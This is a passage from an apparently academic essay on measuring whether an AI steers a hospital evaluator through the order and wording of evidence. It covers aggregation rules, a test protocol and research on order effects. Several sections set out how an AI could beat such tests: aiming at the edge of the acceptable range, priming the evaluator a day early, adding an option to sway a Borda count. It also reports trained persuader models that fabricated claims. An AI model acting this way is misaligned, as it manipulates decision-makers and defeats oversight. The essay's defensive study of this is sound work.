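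Averaging makes sense when several estimates of the same thing err in different directions. Suppose the five endpoints were forecasts of whether the database move will succeed. If it does, the average forecast of 0.55 has a Brier score of about 0.203, which is better than the five forecasts' average score of 0.217. The gap of 0.014 is the variance of the five forecasts, so it would be the same if the move failed. Averaging can't remove an error that all five paths share, but it is still a sensible default for forecasts.

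The argument doesn't carry over to values if there is no truth for the errors to scatter around. Adler similarly argues that advisors should count equally if their preferences make something good, but that advisors who are better judges may deserve more weight if the preferences are only evidence of what is good. So designers who average endpoints because they treat them as evidence should give more weight to the paths with better forecasting records. Counting all five equally fits better with the idea that the endpoints define the informed judgment, but then it is unclear why anyone should want their average.

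Averages need a common scale, too. Adler thinks well-being has one, at least roughly, since we can say that curing someone's headaches would make a bigger difference to their life than a larger television would. But it would be odd to say that giving to one charity would make a bigger difference to their "moral satisfaction" than giving to another. Probabilities avoid this problem, but we can't average endpoints like "approve", "reject" and "wait until spring" without first deciding how far apart they are.

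The average also depends on how many similar paths are on the list. If the designers added a path with the rehearsal first and a "19 in 20 chance of success", evaluators might again end at 0.70. The average would then rise to 0.575, and the move from 0.50 to 0.62 would count as an improvement instead of a worsening. Averages over orders similarly depend on how someone has divided the evidence into items. An extra path can also change the result of a vote. If the added path had instead put the paper records first with a "1 in 20 chance of failure", and ended at 0.35, the vote would have been tied.

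Near-duplicates like these don't change the range, so they don't affect unanimity. Adding a path that widens the range can remove a verdict but can't change it from "better" to "worse". This is the best argument for unanimity when people disagree about which paths to include.

Another difficulty with voting is that the result depends on the question. Suppose the hospital approves plans that reach 0.60. Three of the five endpoints are closer to 0.62 than to 0.50, so a vote would favour the move from 0.50 to 0.62, which turns a rejection into an approval. But three of the five are also below 0.60, so a vote on the plan itself would reject it. The votes conflict because someone who ended at 0.58 thinks 0.62 is more accurate than 0.50 but wouldn't approve the plan.

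Adler considers the Borda count for people who think unanimity leaves too much undecided. Each person ranks the options, and an option gets more points the higher it is ranked. The weakness is that adding a third option can change how the other two compare. Suppose three evaluators rank approval first, rejection second and delay third, while two rank rejection first, delay second and approval third. With two points for first place and one for second, rejection beats approval by 7 to 6. If nobody had mentioned delay, approval would have won by three votes to two. An AI could influence such a count just by suggesting another option.

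The average endpoint is where evaluators would end up, on average, if someone chose their path through the evidence at random. It is therefore a reasonable baseline for checking whether an AI has used order and wording to its own advantage, even if there is no special reason to think it correct.

### Measuring the range

To measure the range in practice, a tester could follow five steps:

1. Fix the evidence in writing, so that nothing changes along with the order and wording.
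2. List the acceptable orders and wordings before seeing how the AI presents the evidence.
3. Randomly assign separate evaluators to the paths and record their endpoints.
4. Repeat each path, and subtract the variation that occurs even when the path stays the same.
5. Have the AI explain the plan to other evaluators, record their judgments before and after, and apply the midpoint rule.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) offers a template for the first three steps. Language models judged a case after receiving evidence in three rounds of equal size. The prosecution condition presented the items most favourable to conviction first, and the defence condition reversed the order. A fixed rule set the order, so no speaker could adapt the evidence to the judge's reactions.

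Testing two opposite orders is a good start, but they may not produce the highest and lowest endpoints, because an item might have the most effect in the middle. Testing every order soon becomes impossible, since six facts can come in 720 orders and ten facts in more than 3.6 million. A random sample of orders will usually miss the extremes and make the range look too narrow. Testers could look for the extremes by asking supporters and opponents of a plan to submit the orders they think would most help their side.

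Step 3 requires separate evaluators because a person can hear about the rehearsal for the first time only once. With people, each endpoint is therefore a group average, which can hide individual effects. If putting the rehearsal first raised half the evaluators' probabilities by 0.20 and lowered the other half's by 0.20, the average would not change. Testers can measure the range of a single language model by restarting it for every path, but they also need to keep the surrounding text fixed. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a sham addition that served as a control reduced the order effect in one model from 41.8 to 16.0 percentage points.

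Ordinary variation among evaluators can make the range look too wide. Suppose evaluators on the same path have endpoints with a standard deviation of 0.20. With 25 evaluators on each of five paths, the highest and lowest path averages would typically be about 0.09 apart even if the path had no effect. With only four on each path, the gap would be about 0.23.

The tester can correct for this by subtracting the variance due to noise. The five hospital endpoints have a variance of 0.0177. If each is the average of 25 evaluators, noise accounts for about 0.0016 of that. Pulling the endpoints towards their average until their variance falls by that amount narrows the range slightly, to between 0.36 and 0.69, and all four verdicts of unanimity stay the same. If each is the average of four evaluators, noise accounts for 0.0100, and the same correction narrows the range to between 0.42 and 0.65.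 The move from 0.50 to 0.85 then becomes a worsening on every path, which the tester would have missed without the correction.

If the AI mentions a relevant fact in step 5 that isn't in the fixed evidence, the tester should add it to the evidence and measure the range again. Otherwise, the test will penalize the AI for informing the evaluator.

Researchers also disagree in practice about how persuasive an AI is. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine published measures of persuasiveness on the same 15 language models. Seven models came first on at least one measure. Among the eight measures that gave reliable results, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Correcting for noise raised it to just 0.29, so the measures must capture different things.

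Refusals explain some of the disagreement. In one measure, a model tries to get another model to say a codeword without noticing. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game and scored zero, although it was among the top two on four of the five measures of rational persuasion. When the researchers excluded refused and empty attempts, the average correlation rose to 0.34. An informed-judgment test would also need to record refusals separately, because an AI that declines to explain the hospital plan leaves the evaluator at 0.50, regardless of where its explanation could have moved them.

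None of the nine measures compares the listener's final view with the view they would reach on the full evidence. They measure things like changes of stance, dollars donated and a judge's preference between two texts. A range would allow that comparison, but testers would still have to choose the conversations and the evaluators. In one of the measures, models try to persuade a simulated person with one of two personalities to eat less meat. The models' rankings for the two personalities had a correlation of −0.30, so the models that did well with one tended to do badly with the other. Similarly, testers might learn little about how an AI affects nurses from a range they measured with hospital managers.

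Dementaviciute and colleagues also found that most measures placed the smallest models near the bottom, but that among the five frontier models the average correlation was zero. Testers who trusted only what all the measures agreed on could draw some conclusions about weak models but almost none about the strongest ones, which concern regulators most.

### How far a speaker can steer

The width of the range measures how far a speaker can move the evaluator's judgment without changing the facts. In the hospital case, a speaker who chooses both the order and the wording can move it by 0.35. A speaker who chooses only the order can move it by 0.20 when the briefing is worded in terms of success and by 0.23 when it is worded in terms of failure. If approval requires 0.60, a speaker who controls both can determine the outcome.

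An AI that wants approval can aim for the upper edge of the range and leave the evaluator at 0.70. The midpoint between 0.50 and 0.70 is 0.60, which is inside the range, so there is no unanimous verdict against the AI. The same is true of an AI that wants rejection and aims for 0.35. The midpoint rule alone would even let an AI move the evaluator from 0.50 to anywhere between 0.20 and 0.90 without a clear verdict against it. This zone is always twice as wide as the range itself, unless it runs into 0 or 1. Requiring the final judgment to lie inside the range cuts the zone in half, but the AI can still choose whichever edge it prefers.

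Training could produce an AI like this without anyone intending it. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each trial had a fixed set of evidence, and the reward depended on how much the prosecutor raised a juror model's belief that the defendant should be convicted. When that belief started at 0.10, the smallest prosecutor model raised it by 0.49 on average before training and by 0.86 afterwards. The number of claims it fabricated also rose, from about one per trial to more than six.

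A tester can catch fabrications by checking them against the evidence, but permitted techniques are harder to catch. Wei and colleagues classified 31 of 42 persuasion strategies, including anchoring, as aligned and the other 11 as misaligned. Anchoring was associated with larger changes in belief after they adjusted for differences between cases, models and instructions. It may not have caused those changes, but if it did, rewarding a model for changing beliefs would encourage anchoring. In a further experiment, the researchers penalized the misaligned strategies and cut their use by more than half, but that penalty would give a model no reason to stop anchoring.

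Steering of this kind is easier to detect over many decisions than in one. For each plan, the tester could compare the evaluator's final judgment with the median of the judgments that randomly chosen paths produce. If the AI isn't steering, the evaluator's judgment should be above the median about half the time. If it were above the median on at least 15 of 20 plans, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since it would produce such a result only about 2% of the time. The AI would then be shifting the hospital's decisions, whether or not it meant to win approval, and the hospital could ask it to vary the order of the evidence.

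### Who decides which paths count?

Whoever lists the acceptable paths has some control over the verdict. If the designers excluded the two paths that start with the paper records, the range would run from 0.58 to 0.70, and the move from 0.50 to 0.62 would count as an improvement under every remaining path.

Researchers don't agree on what to exclude. Wei and colleagues' aligned strategies include anchoring, framing, time pressure and presenting information that confirms what someone already believes, but El-Sayed and colleagues list anchoring and framing among the mechanisms of manipulation. A briefing that opened with an irrelevant high number might therefore be acceptable under the first list but not the second.

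Including every endpoint a person could reach isn't neutral. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* applies a unanimity rule to all the preferences a person could come to have. An AI's behaviour is "unambiguously desirable" if each of those sets of preferences rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. In one example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently never wants to see conspiracy theories, but he always would if he became a conspiracy theorist. Both sets of preferences have a veto, even though the AI would have created the second, so doing nothing is the only behaviour that passes. The paper acknowledges this as the approach's main drawback. It suggests that if an AI can't do anything unambiguously good, people should perhaps reconsider whether to build it.

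Taking the veto away from the converted Bob would make the rule less cautious, but somebody would then have to decide which kinds of influence are illegitimate. Unanimity was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid that decision.

Designers could start with the paths that both sides accept before they know where those paths lead. Supporters and opponents of the hospital plan might agree that either fact may come first, that both wordings are fair, and that false deadlines and a month of frightening photographs should be excluded. They wouldn't have to agree on which path is best. For a disputed path, the tester could calculate the verdict with and without it. Often the verdict would be the same. For instance, the move from 0.50 to 0.95 would still count as worse on every path unless the disputed path ended at 0.725 or above.

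Even a fair list might produce a very wide range. If the endpoints ran from 0.10 to 0.90, no move from 0.50 would get a verdict, and an AI could do as it liked. Adler similarly worries that unanimity makes too many options incomparable. The hospital would still learn that this evaluator's approval means little, because someone could have obtained a rejection with the same facts. It could then ask for more evidence or find an evaluator who is harder to steer. But it shouldn't simply choose the evaluator with the narrowest range, because someone who ignores the evidence and always answers 0.60 has a range of zero.

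### Taking the order out of the AI's hands

The hospital could choose each evaluator's path at random. Evaluators would then end at 0.55 on average, and the AI could gain nothing by choosing the order or wording. Each decision would still depend on luck, since at a threshold of 0.60, two of the five paths lead to approval and three to rejection. Using several evaluators on different paths would reduce the role of luck, but the hospital would then need a rule for combining their judgments.

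Alternatively, an opponent of the plan could choose the path. A skilled opponent would take the evaluator to 0.35, and the plan would fail. If a plan still reached 0.60, the hospital would know that every other path also led to approval, without having measured the range. This is a good precaution for something irreversible, like shredding the records. It may be too strict for routine decisions, because it gives the opponent the control that it takes from the AI.

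The two sides could also split the choice. If the AI picks the wording and the opponent then picks the order, the AI will use the success wording, the opponent will put the paper records first, and the evaluator will end at 0.50. If the AI picks the order and the opponent then picks the wording, the evaluator will end at 0.58. These endpoints differ by only 0.08, compared with 0.35 when one side controls both wording and order, and both lead to rejection.

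This assumes that the opponent can predict how the evaluator will react. An AI that has briefed thousands of evaluators may be much better at this than a human opponent who has briefed a few. Suppose the AI had chosen to speak of success and the opponent wrongly expected the last fact to count most. The opponent would then save the paper records for the end, and the evaluator would finish at 0.70.

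## Can removing inconsistencies remove order dependence?

The hospital wouldn't need coin tosses or hostile speakers if its evaluator reached the same verdict in every order. On the Bayesian view, the evaluator would only have to correct a mistake, since coherent credences come out the same whichever fact arrives first. But most people don't keep track of credences. They accept some claims, reject others, and try not to contradict themselves. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) work out which mistake makes this kind of reasoner's verdicts depend on order. They build on the model in List's *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2002; journal version 2004).

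### How earlier conclusions overrule later ones

In one of List's examples, someone reasons validly from the same inclinations but reaches opposite conclusions about compulsory national service, depending on what they consider first. They are inclined to accept that young people should be free to decide their own plans after school, and that if so, national service isn't justifiable. They are also inclined to accept that national service reduces crime by young people, and that if it does, it is justifiable. If they consider freedom first, they conclude that national service isn't justifiable. When they then agree that it reduces crime, they have to deny that this would justify it. If they consider crime first, they conclude that national service is justifiable, and end up denying that young people should be free to decide.

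In the model, an *initial disposition* is the judgment someone would make about a claim if they considered it on its own. A *decision path* is the order in which they consider the claims. This can differ from the speaker's order, since a listener may think of the risks while the speaker is still describing the benefits. Gold and List also let a decision path represent how prominent each claim is for the person, or how much weight they give it.

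The *modus ponens rule* resolves conflicts as each claim is considered. If the claims a person has already accepted imply the next claim, the person accepts it, and if they imply its negation, the person accepts the negation, regardless of what he or she was disposed to think. If they imply neither, the person follows his or her disposition.

Dispositions are *implicitly inconsistent* about a claim Q if they include one consistent set of claims that implies Q and another that implies not-Q. List proved that, under the modus ponens rule, one decision path leads to Q and another to not-Q if and only if the person's dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about Q.

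To see why inconsistency is enough, suppose the dispositions contain two such sets, one implying Q and the other implying not-Q. If the person starts with the set that implies Q, they accept every member, because the set is consistent and so no member conflicts with those before it. They then have to accept Q. If they start with the other set, they have to accept not-Q.

Now suppose we know only that one path leads to Q and another to not-Q. On the first path, the person accepted some claims because they were disposed to, and the rest because earlier claims implied them. The claims they accepted by disposition therefore imply everything they accepted, including Q. Those claims are also consistent with one another, because the rule forbids accepting a claim that conflicts with any already accepted. The other path likewise yields a consistent set of claims that implies not-Q, so the person's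 dispositions must have been implicitly inconsistent from the start.

### Two principles in the disease problem

Gold and List use the theorem to explain the disease problem, where most people preferred the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. They imagine one person who accepts all the facts. The certain program will definitely save some people and definitely leave others to die, while the gamble might save nobody or might save everybody. This person is also disposed to accept two principles:

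- It is not worth taking the risk that nobody will be saved.
- It is unacceptable to consign some people to certain death.

Given the facts, the first principle implies that the certain program is better, and the second implies that the gamble is. The person has no view about which is better until they consider one of these arguments. The "saved" wording brings the first argument to mind, so they prefer the certain program, while the "die" wording brings the second to mind, so they prefer the gamble.

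Gold and List's imaginary person stops thinking once they have a preference, but thinking further wouldn't necessarily remove the order dependence. Suppose they already prefer the certain program and then agree that it condemns some people to death, while the gamble might not. Under the modus ponens rule, they must reject the principle about certain death.

Conflicting principles don't guarantee a framing effect. Gold and List distinguish two conditions. The logical condition is that two decision paths lead to opposite decisions, and the empirical condition is that two ways of presenting the problem actually lead the person to follow those paths. The theorem is only about the logical condition. An evaluator who always thinks about the worst case first, whatever the speaker opens with, could have badly inconsistent views and still give the same verdict every time. So a tester who finds no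 order effect can't infer that the evaluator's views are consistent, because an untried presentation might reveal a conflict.

Changing the question can also change the decision path. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared bets like these two:

- an 80% chance of winning $2 and a 20% chance of losing $1
- a 20% chance of winning $9 and an 80% chance of losing 50 cents

Each bet is worth $1.40 on average. In a casino, 81% of the people who chose the bet with the better chance of winning put a higher selling price on the other bet. Gold and List attribute such reversals to a conflict between two principles, one favouring the better chance and the other favouring the bigger prize. People may think of the better chance when they choose a bet and of the bigger prize when they name a price. An evaluator at the hospital might likewise treat the plan differently when asked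 for a decision than when asked for a budget.

A rival account, *A non-monotonic intensional framework for framing effects* (2014), links framing effects to failures of extensionality, the logical principle that describing the same thing in different words shouldn't change what follows. If people merely failed to recognize that two descriptions are equivalent, pointing this out should be enough to remove the framing effect. But on Gold and List's account, someone could recognize the equivalence and still have to give up one of their principles. That fits Tversky and Kahneman's observation that people who notice such an inconsistency are often unsure how to resolve it.

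### Six orders, three endpoints

Path dependence can arise from just three claims. Suppose the hospital evaluator is disposed to accept each of these:

- P: The plan has passed a realistic rehearsal.
- If P then Q: If the plan has passed a realistic rehearsal, the hospital should approve it.
- Not-Q: The hospital should not approve the plan.

The third is the evaluator's reaction to the thought of two days on paper. No two of these claims are direct opposites, so the evaluator may not notice a problem. But any two imply that the remaining one is false, so the evaluator has to reject whichever comes last.

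| Orders | Claim the evaluator overrules | Endpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P, if P then Q, not-Q; or if P then Q, P, not-Q | Not-Q | Approve the plan. |
| P, not-Q, if P then Q; or not-Q, P, if P then Q | If P then Q | Reject the plan, because a realistic rehearsal isn't enough. |
| If P then Q, not-Q, P; or not-Q, if P then Q, P | P | Reject the plan, because it hasn't passed a realistic rehearsal. |

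The evaluator considers every claim in each of the six orders, so considering everything doesn't remove path dependence. They also end with internally consistent views each time, and might reasonably feel that they had thought the matter through. After one of the two kinds of rejection, the evaluator might approve the plan if the team ran a better rehearsal, but after the other, no rehearsal would be enough.

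The bottom row may look strange, because the evaluator changes their mind about a fact to protect a verdict. Gold and List think people might sometimes do this, but that only experiments can settle it. If we excluded the two orders in that row, two of the remaining four would lead to approval and two to rejection. If we required the evaluator to settle the facts first, only the two orders that start with P would remain, and they would still lead to opposite verdicts.

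People may do better than the model when they see both sides at once. *The Logic of Framing* (Den Haan, 2015) discusses an experiment by Anton Kühberger in which the descriptions of the disease programs gave both the number who would be saved and the number who would die. The framing effect disappeared, and the order of the numbers made no difference. Den Haan thinks people usually stop at a tentative conclusion, based on whatever the wording brings to mind, and may revise it if they consider more. The modus ponens rule doesn't allow such revision.

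Gold and List could reply that a full description stops the wording from determining the decision path. Each person might then start with the principle that matters more to them, regardless of which one the page mentions first. This would explain Kühberger's result, but it requires an assumption about what determines the decision path, which the model doesn't specify. The conflict between the principles would also remain, and another presentation might reveal it.

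### Dividing the evidence

If the tester chose one of the six orders at random, the evaluator would approve the plan a third of the time. But that fraction isn't a fair summary of their views, because it depends on how the evidence is divided into claims. P contains two claims, that the rehearsal finished without an error and that it was realistic. Suppose someone lists them separately and changes the rule to "if both are true, the hospital should approve the plan". The evidence is the same, but there are now four claims and 24 orders. Any three of the claims imply that the fourth is false, so the evaluator again overrules whichever comes last. Not-Q comes last in six of the 24 orders, so the chance of approval falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

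If P is split into n parts, the chance is 1/(n + 2), so an opponent who broke the rehearsal report into ten separate claims could reduce it to 1/12 without saying anything new. A supporter could instead split the opposing claim. If the move could happen in March or April, "the hospital should not approve the plan" could become "not in March" and "not in April". With P as a single claim again, there would be four claims, and the evaluator would approve the move for one of the months whenever either refusal came last, which happens in half of the orders.

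The tester could reduce this problem by keeping the parts of P together and shuffling only the larger groups. The chance of approval would then return to 1/3. But the evidence doesn't come already divided into groups, so someone has to decide which parts belong together.

Logicians have found a related problem in belief revision, the study of how to change a set of beliefs given new information. Delgrande and Jin (2012) distinguish revising by two separate claims from revising by a single claim that joins them with "and". They argue that this seemingly harmless distinction has significant consequences when people revise their beliefs repeatedly. An average over orders therefore can't define the informed judgment unless someone also justifies how they divided the evidence.

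### Letting later claims win

Perhaps the order dependence comes from the modus ponens rule, which favours whatever the evaluator accepts first. Gold and List mention the opposite, a modus tollens rule, under which people keep their disposition on the new claim and revise what they accepted before. Standard theories of belief revision also give priority to new information. *Dynamics of Beliefs* explains that they usually require people to believe the new information after the revision.

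The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) notes that adding a belief may require changes to others to keep the set consistent. The need for consistency doesn't determine which older belief should go. In the hospital case, the evaluator could give up the first claim they considered instead of the last. The six orders would still lead to the same three endpoints, two orders to each. The same would be true if they gave up the second claim.

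A fixed ranking of the claims reduces order dependence but doesn't remove it. Suppose the evaluator is most sure about the rehearsal, less sure about the rule, and least sure that the hospital should reject the plan. If the rehearsal or the rule comes last, they give up the rejection and approve the plan. But if the rejection comes last, they have to accept it because it is new, so they give up the rule. Of the six possible orders, four lead to approval and two to rejection.

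Order stops mattering only if the evaluator also applies the ranking to the newest claim, in which case they would give up the rejection in all six orders. But a different ranking would have produced a different verdict. If the evaluator's confidence in each claim depends on what they heard first, an AI could influence the ranking before the evaluator applies it.

### Making the views consistent first

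A more direct remedy is to remove the inconsistency before considering the plan. List shows that, in his model, path dependence cannot occur if a person's dispositions are consistent and include everything that follows from them. This supports the view that path dependence comes from a mistake, at least for reasoners who follow the modus ponens rule.

Consistency alone doesn't remove order dependence. Suppose the evaluator drops their objection to the plan but hasn't yet noticed that the rehearsal and the rule support approval. Their dispositions are now consistent. If they consider the rehearsal and the rule first, they approve the plan. But if they first consider whether to approve it, they have no inclination, so they move on without a verdict and never return. List calls this weak path dependence, because the two paths lead to different results but not contradictory ones. The evaluator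 can avoid it by drawing all the conclusions that follow from their views before they start.

Deciding which claim to give up is harder. Dropping any one of the three would make the evaluator consistent, and each repair corresponds to one of the three endpoints in the table, but there is no logical reason to prefer one. If the evaluator examines the claims one at a time and gives up whichever comes last, the order effect has only moved to an earlier stage, where a tester who varied the order of the briefing wouldn't detect it. An AI could exploit this by asking, a day before the briefing, whether the evaluator would really turn down a plan that had passed a realistic rehearsal.

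A cautious evaluator could accept only the conclusions that hold after every repair. Each of the three endpoints keeps two of the original claims, so the evaluator would conclude that at least two of them are true. That conclusion doesn't depend on order, but it isn't enough to decide whether to approve the plan.

A panel would not necessarily settle the matter for the hospital. Suppose it has three members, and each holds the views in a different row of the table. Each member is consistent, but two of them accept P, two accept "if P then Q", and two accept not-Q. If the panel votes on one claim at a time and treats earlier votes as binding, it faces the same conflict that the single evaluator started with. As with the three copies of the evaluator who voted on pairs of options, whoever sets the agenda can choose the verdict.

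Other voting methods don't remove the difficulty. List proves that no method of combining the members' views on each claim can always avoid path dependence if it counts everyone equally, works for every combination of consistent views, and gives a verdict on every claim. Requiring unanimity avoids path dependence, but this panel wouldn't agree on any of the three claims.

### Weighing claims by degree

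All of this assumes that people either accept a claim or don't. List acknowledges this limitation and suggests that the model could be extended to degrees of belief. An apparent inconsistency can disappear when beliefs come in degrees. Since at least one of the evaluator's three claims must be false, their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. An evaluator who is 2/3 confident in each claim gives each a 1/3 chance of being false, which adds up to exactly 1, so they can consistently think that each claim is probably true.

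If this evaluator accepted every claim that seemed more likely than not, they would accept all three and become vulnerable to order effects. If they kept the probabilities instead, their confidence in Q would be 1/3 whichever claim they thought about first. It would also stay at 1/3 if someone split P into parts, as long as the evaluator's confidence in P as a whole didn't change.

Real people's probabilities may be inconsistent. Suppose the evaluator is 0.8 confident in P, 0.8 in the rule and 0.7 in not-Q. The probabilities that each claim is false add up to 0.7, when they should add up to at least 1. If the evaluator keeps the first two numbers and lowers the third as little as possible, their confidence in Q becomes 0.6. If they keep the 0.7 for not-Q and lower either of the others, their confidence in Q becomes 0.3. Once again, the result depends on which claims they settle first.

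They could avoid this by lowering all three numbers by 0.1, which gives Q a probability of 0.4 in any order. But the result would still depend on how someone had divided the evidence into claims. If the two parts of P were separate claims, each with a probability of 0.9, the evaluator would spread the same total correction over four claims. Each would fall by 0.075, and Q would end at 0.375. Degrees of belief, like the all-or-nothing model, allow more than one way to become coherent.

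The disease problem gives some reason to doubt List's view that all-or-nothing acceptance is more plausible for claims about values than for claims about facts. Taken literally, the first principle would require a government to save one person for certain rather than accept a 99% chance of saving all 600, and hardly anyone would agree with that. People probably think instead that certain rescue counts in favour of a program and certain death counts against it, and these views don't contradict each other. This would also help answer den Haan, who doubts that the 28% who took the gamble under the "saved" wording simply lacked such natural principles. They might have shared both principles with everyone else but weighed them differently.

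If people's values work this way, the theorem applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. An idealized evaluator should correct a real contradiction, and doing so might remove some order effects. But the hospital evaluator may think only that the rehearsal counts for the plan and the paper records count against it, without believing that every well-rehearsed plan deserves approval or that every plan that risks two days on paper records deserves rejection. If the order of the briefing affects how much each one counts, there may be no contradiction to remove.

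Philosophers disagree about whether that would be irrational. *Rational framing effects* (Bermúdez, 2022) separates simple cases like the disease problem, where a frame primes a response, from more complicated ones, where frames can play a part in reflection. An evaluator might learn something about their own values by considering first better record-keeping and then staff working without records, but they would need more than consistency to decide how to weigh the two.

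## How strong the effects are in people

If the order of a briefing changes how much each fact counts, the size of the change matters to the informed-judgment test. Psychologists and economists have often found shifts of ten percentage points or more, and some persist even when the evaluator slows down, knows the subject well and tries harder to be fair. Testers could treat a shift of one or two percentage points as noise, and they could tolerate a larger one if it disappeared under any of those conditions.

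### How a belief moves

In *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model, which predicts when early evidence will have more influence and when late evidence will. A person starts with some degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, and adjusts it as each item of evidence arrives. Each item has a strength between −1 and +1. For evidence that simply counts for or against the claim, the rules are:

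after a favourable item: new belief = old belief + sensitivity × strength × (1 − old belief)

after an unfavourable item: new belief = old belief + sensitivity × strength × old belief

Sensitivity to evidence runs from 0, for someone who ignores it, to 1. Supporting evidence removes a share of a person's doubt, and opposing evidence removes a share of their belief. The same opposing evidence therefore lowers a confident person's belief more than a doubtful person's.

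Suppose the hospital evaluator starts at 0.5 and has full sensitivity. The clean rehearsal has a strength of +0.6, and the prospect of two days on paper has a strength of −0.6.

| Order | At the start | After one fact | After both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rehearsal, then paper records | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Paper records, then rehearsal | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

In the first row, the rehearsal removes 60% of the evaluator's doubt, raising belief to 0.80, and the paper records then remove 60% of that belief. In the second row, the rehearsal comes last, when there is more doubt to remove. A Bayesian who thought the two facts equally strong would finish at 0.50 in either order.

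The gap of 0.36 between the endpoints is the product of the two items' strengths, 0.6 × 0.6. If the starting belief is C, the favourable item has strength a and the unfavourable one has strength b, a person with full sensitivity ends at (C + a(1 − C))(1 − b) when the good news comes first, and at C(1 − b) + a(1 − C(1 − b)) when it comes last. The second exceeds the first by ab, whatever C is. Two items of strength 0.2 would produce a gap of only 0.04. Under the model, then, order should hardly matter when the evidence is weak, and should matter most when strong items conflict. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) confirmed that recency grows as conflicting items get further apart in value.

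If both items of evidence are favourable, the person's doubt shrinks by the same two factors in either order, so their final belief is the same. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies this prediction to auditors, who often judge a company's accounts from a series of findings.

The model can also produce primacy. People may tire or begin to make up their minds, so that each item affects them less than the one before. If the evaluator's sensitivity falls from 1 to 0.2 between the two facts, they end at 0.70 if they hear about the rehearsal first and 0.30 if they hear about it last. With these strengths, the two orders give the same result only if sensitivity falls to 0.625.

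The way someone asks for the judgment matters as well. A person who reports a belief after every item adjusts it each time. A person who reports only at the end may form a first impression and then make a single adjustment for everything else, which favours whatever came first. Hogarth and Einhorn expect people to work through complex material item by item in any case. For evidence that points both ways, their predictions are:

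| Evidence | Judgment after every item | One judgment at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| A few complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Many items | Primacy | Primacy |

If the model is right, an AI that wanted approval for its plan would need to know how the hospital collects verdicts. When the evidence is a few simple facts, the AI should present the rehearsal last if the evaluator gives a running score, and first if the evaluator votes once at the end.

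### Doctors, jurors and investors

Recency after item-by-item judgments is the best supported of these predictions. George Bergus and colleagues (1998) asked 315 physicians to estimate the probability that a patient had an infection. Their average estimate began at 0.67. Among physicians who next read her history and examination, it rose to 0.78, then fell to 0.51 after they saw the laboratory tests. Among those who saw the tests first, it fell to 0.44, then rose to 0.59 after they read the history and examination. Both groups ended with the same information, but their final averages differed by 0.08.

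The psychologists Jennifer Trueblood and Jerome Busemeyer found larger gaps among 291 students who judged fictional criminal cases. The average probability of guilt was 0.46 before any evidence. It ended at 0.54 when a strong prosecution spoke before a strong defence, and at 0.69 when the defence went first. These figures allow a rough check on the model. The prosecution alone raised the average to 0.805, removing 64% of the students' doubt, and the defence alone lowered it to 0.278, removing 39% of their belief in guilt. If each side had removed the same share when it spoke second, the averages would have ended at 0.49 and 0.74, a gap of 0.25 instead of 0.15. The model predicts the right direction but too large a gap, unless the second speaker moved people only about 85% to 90% as much as it would have by speaking first.

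Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park reported in 1988 that when people form a judgment as the evidence arrives, what they later remember is only weakly related to the judgment. Forgetting is therefore not the obvious explanation for these effects.

The model's predictions for long series have been less accurate. Pinsker gave nonprofessional investors as many as 40 items of information and found recency in every condition, although the model predicts primacy. The effect was smaller when the investors received the items together, but it didn't disappear. Pietsch and Messier (2017) reviewed research on accounting, auditing and tax and likewise report that studies generally find recency, although several variables outside the original model reduce it. Giving a tentative verdict can also influence the final one, as it did for students playing jurors in an experiment described in *Evaluating the validity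 of testimony*.

These figures are all averages, and an average gap of ten points could mean that everyone shifts by ten points or that a few people shift by much more. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, distinguished between these possibilities by showing the same people equivalent evidence in different orders. Participants guessed which of two decks of cards a computer had chosen, one mostly blue and the other mostly orange. They saw four cards, one at a time, and reported a probability after each. In the version with weaker evidence, six of the ten cards in each deck were of its main colour. After two blue cards and one orange card, in any order, the probability of the blue deck should be 0.60.

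Reports were nine points lower when the orange card came last than when it came first or second, even though the average report, 0.58, looks like excellent reasoning. A statistical model that sorted participants by their answers put only a quarter to a third of them in the group that order affected. The others showed almost no order effect. In the affected group, reports were 25 to 57 points lower when the conflicting card came last, depending on the version and the number of cards, and participants often ended up favouring the orange deck although most of the cards were blue.

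The screen in this experiment displayed every card participants had drawn, so they didn't have to remember them. The overreaction passed quickly. When another blue card followed the orange one, the group's reports came back into line with those from other orders. In a separate experiment, Kieren and colleagues (2025) found the same overreaction and correction by comparing different people who saw different sequences. So a hospital that tested a group of evaluators and found a modest average effect could still have a few whom an AI could swing from approval to rejection with its last sentence.

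Sarnoff also found path dependence that did not involve order, and this effect was widespread. After the four-card rounds, the same participants received a starting probability on a wheel. Before seeing a card, they reported what their new probability would be if the card were blue and if it were orange. If a probability sums up everything a person has learned, the same number and the same card should lead to the same answer. But participants gave more extreme answers when they had reached the number themselves than when they were given it. After a fourth card that agreed with the majority, the difference was 7 points with the weaker evidence and 14 with the stronger. An evaluator who has reached 0.70 through an hour of conversation with an AI may therefore respond to the next fact differently from a colleague who has just read "0.70" in a report.

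### Starting from an arbitrary number

Anchoring is harder to justify than most order effects, because the anchor can be plainly irrelevant. In a classic demonstration published in 1974, Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune, numbered 0 to 100, that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

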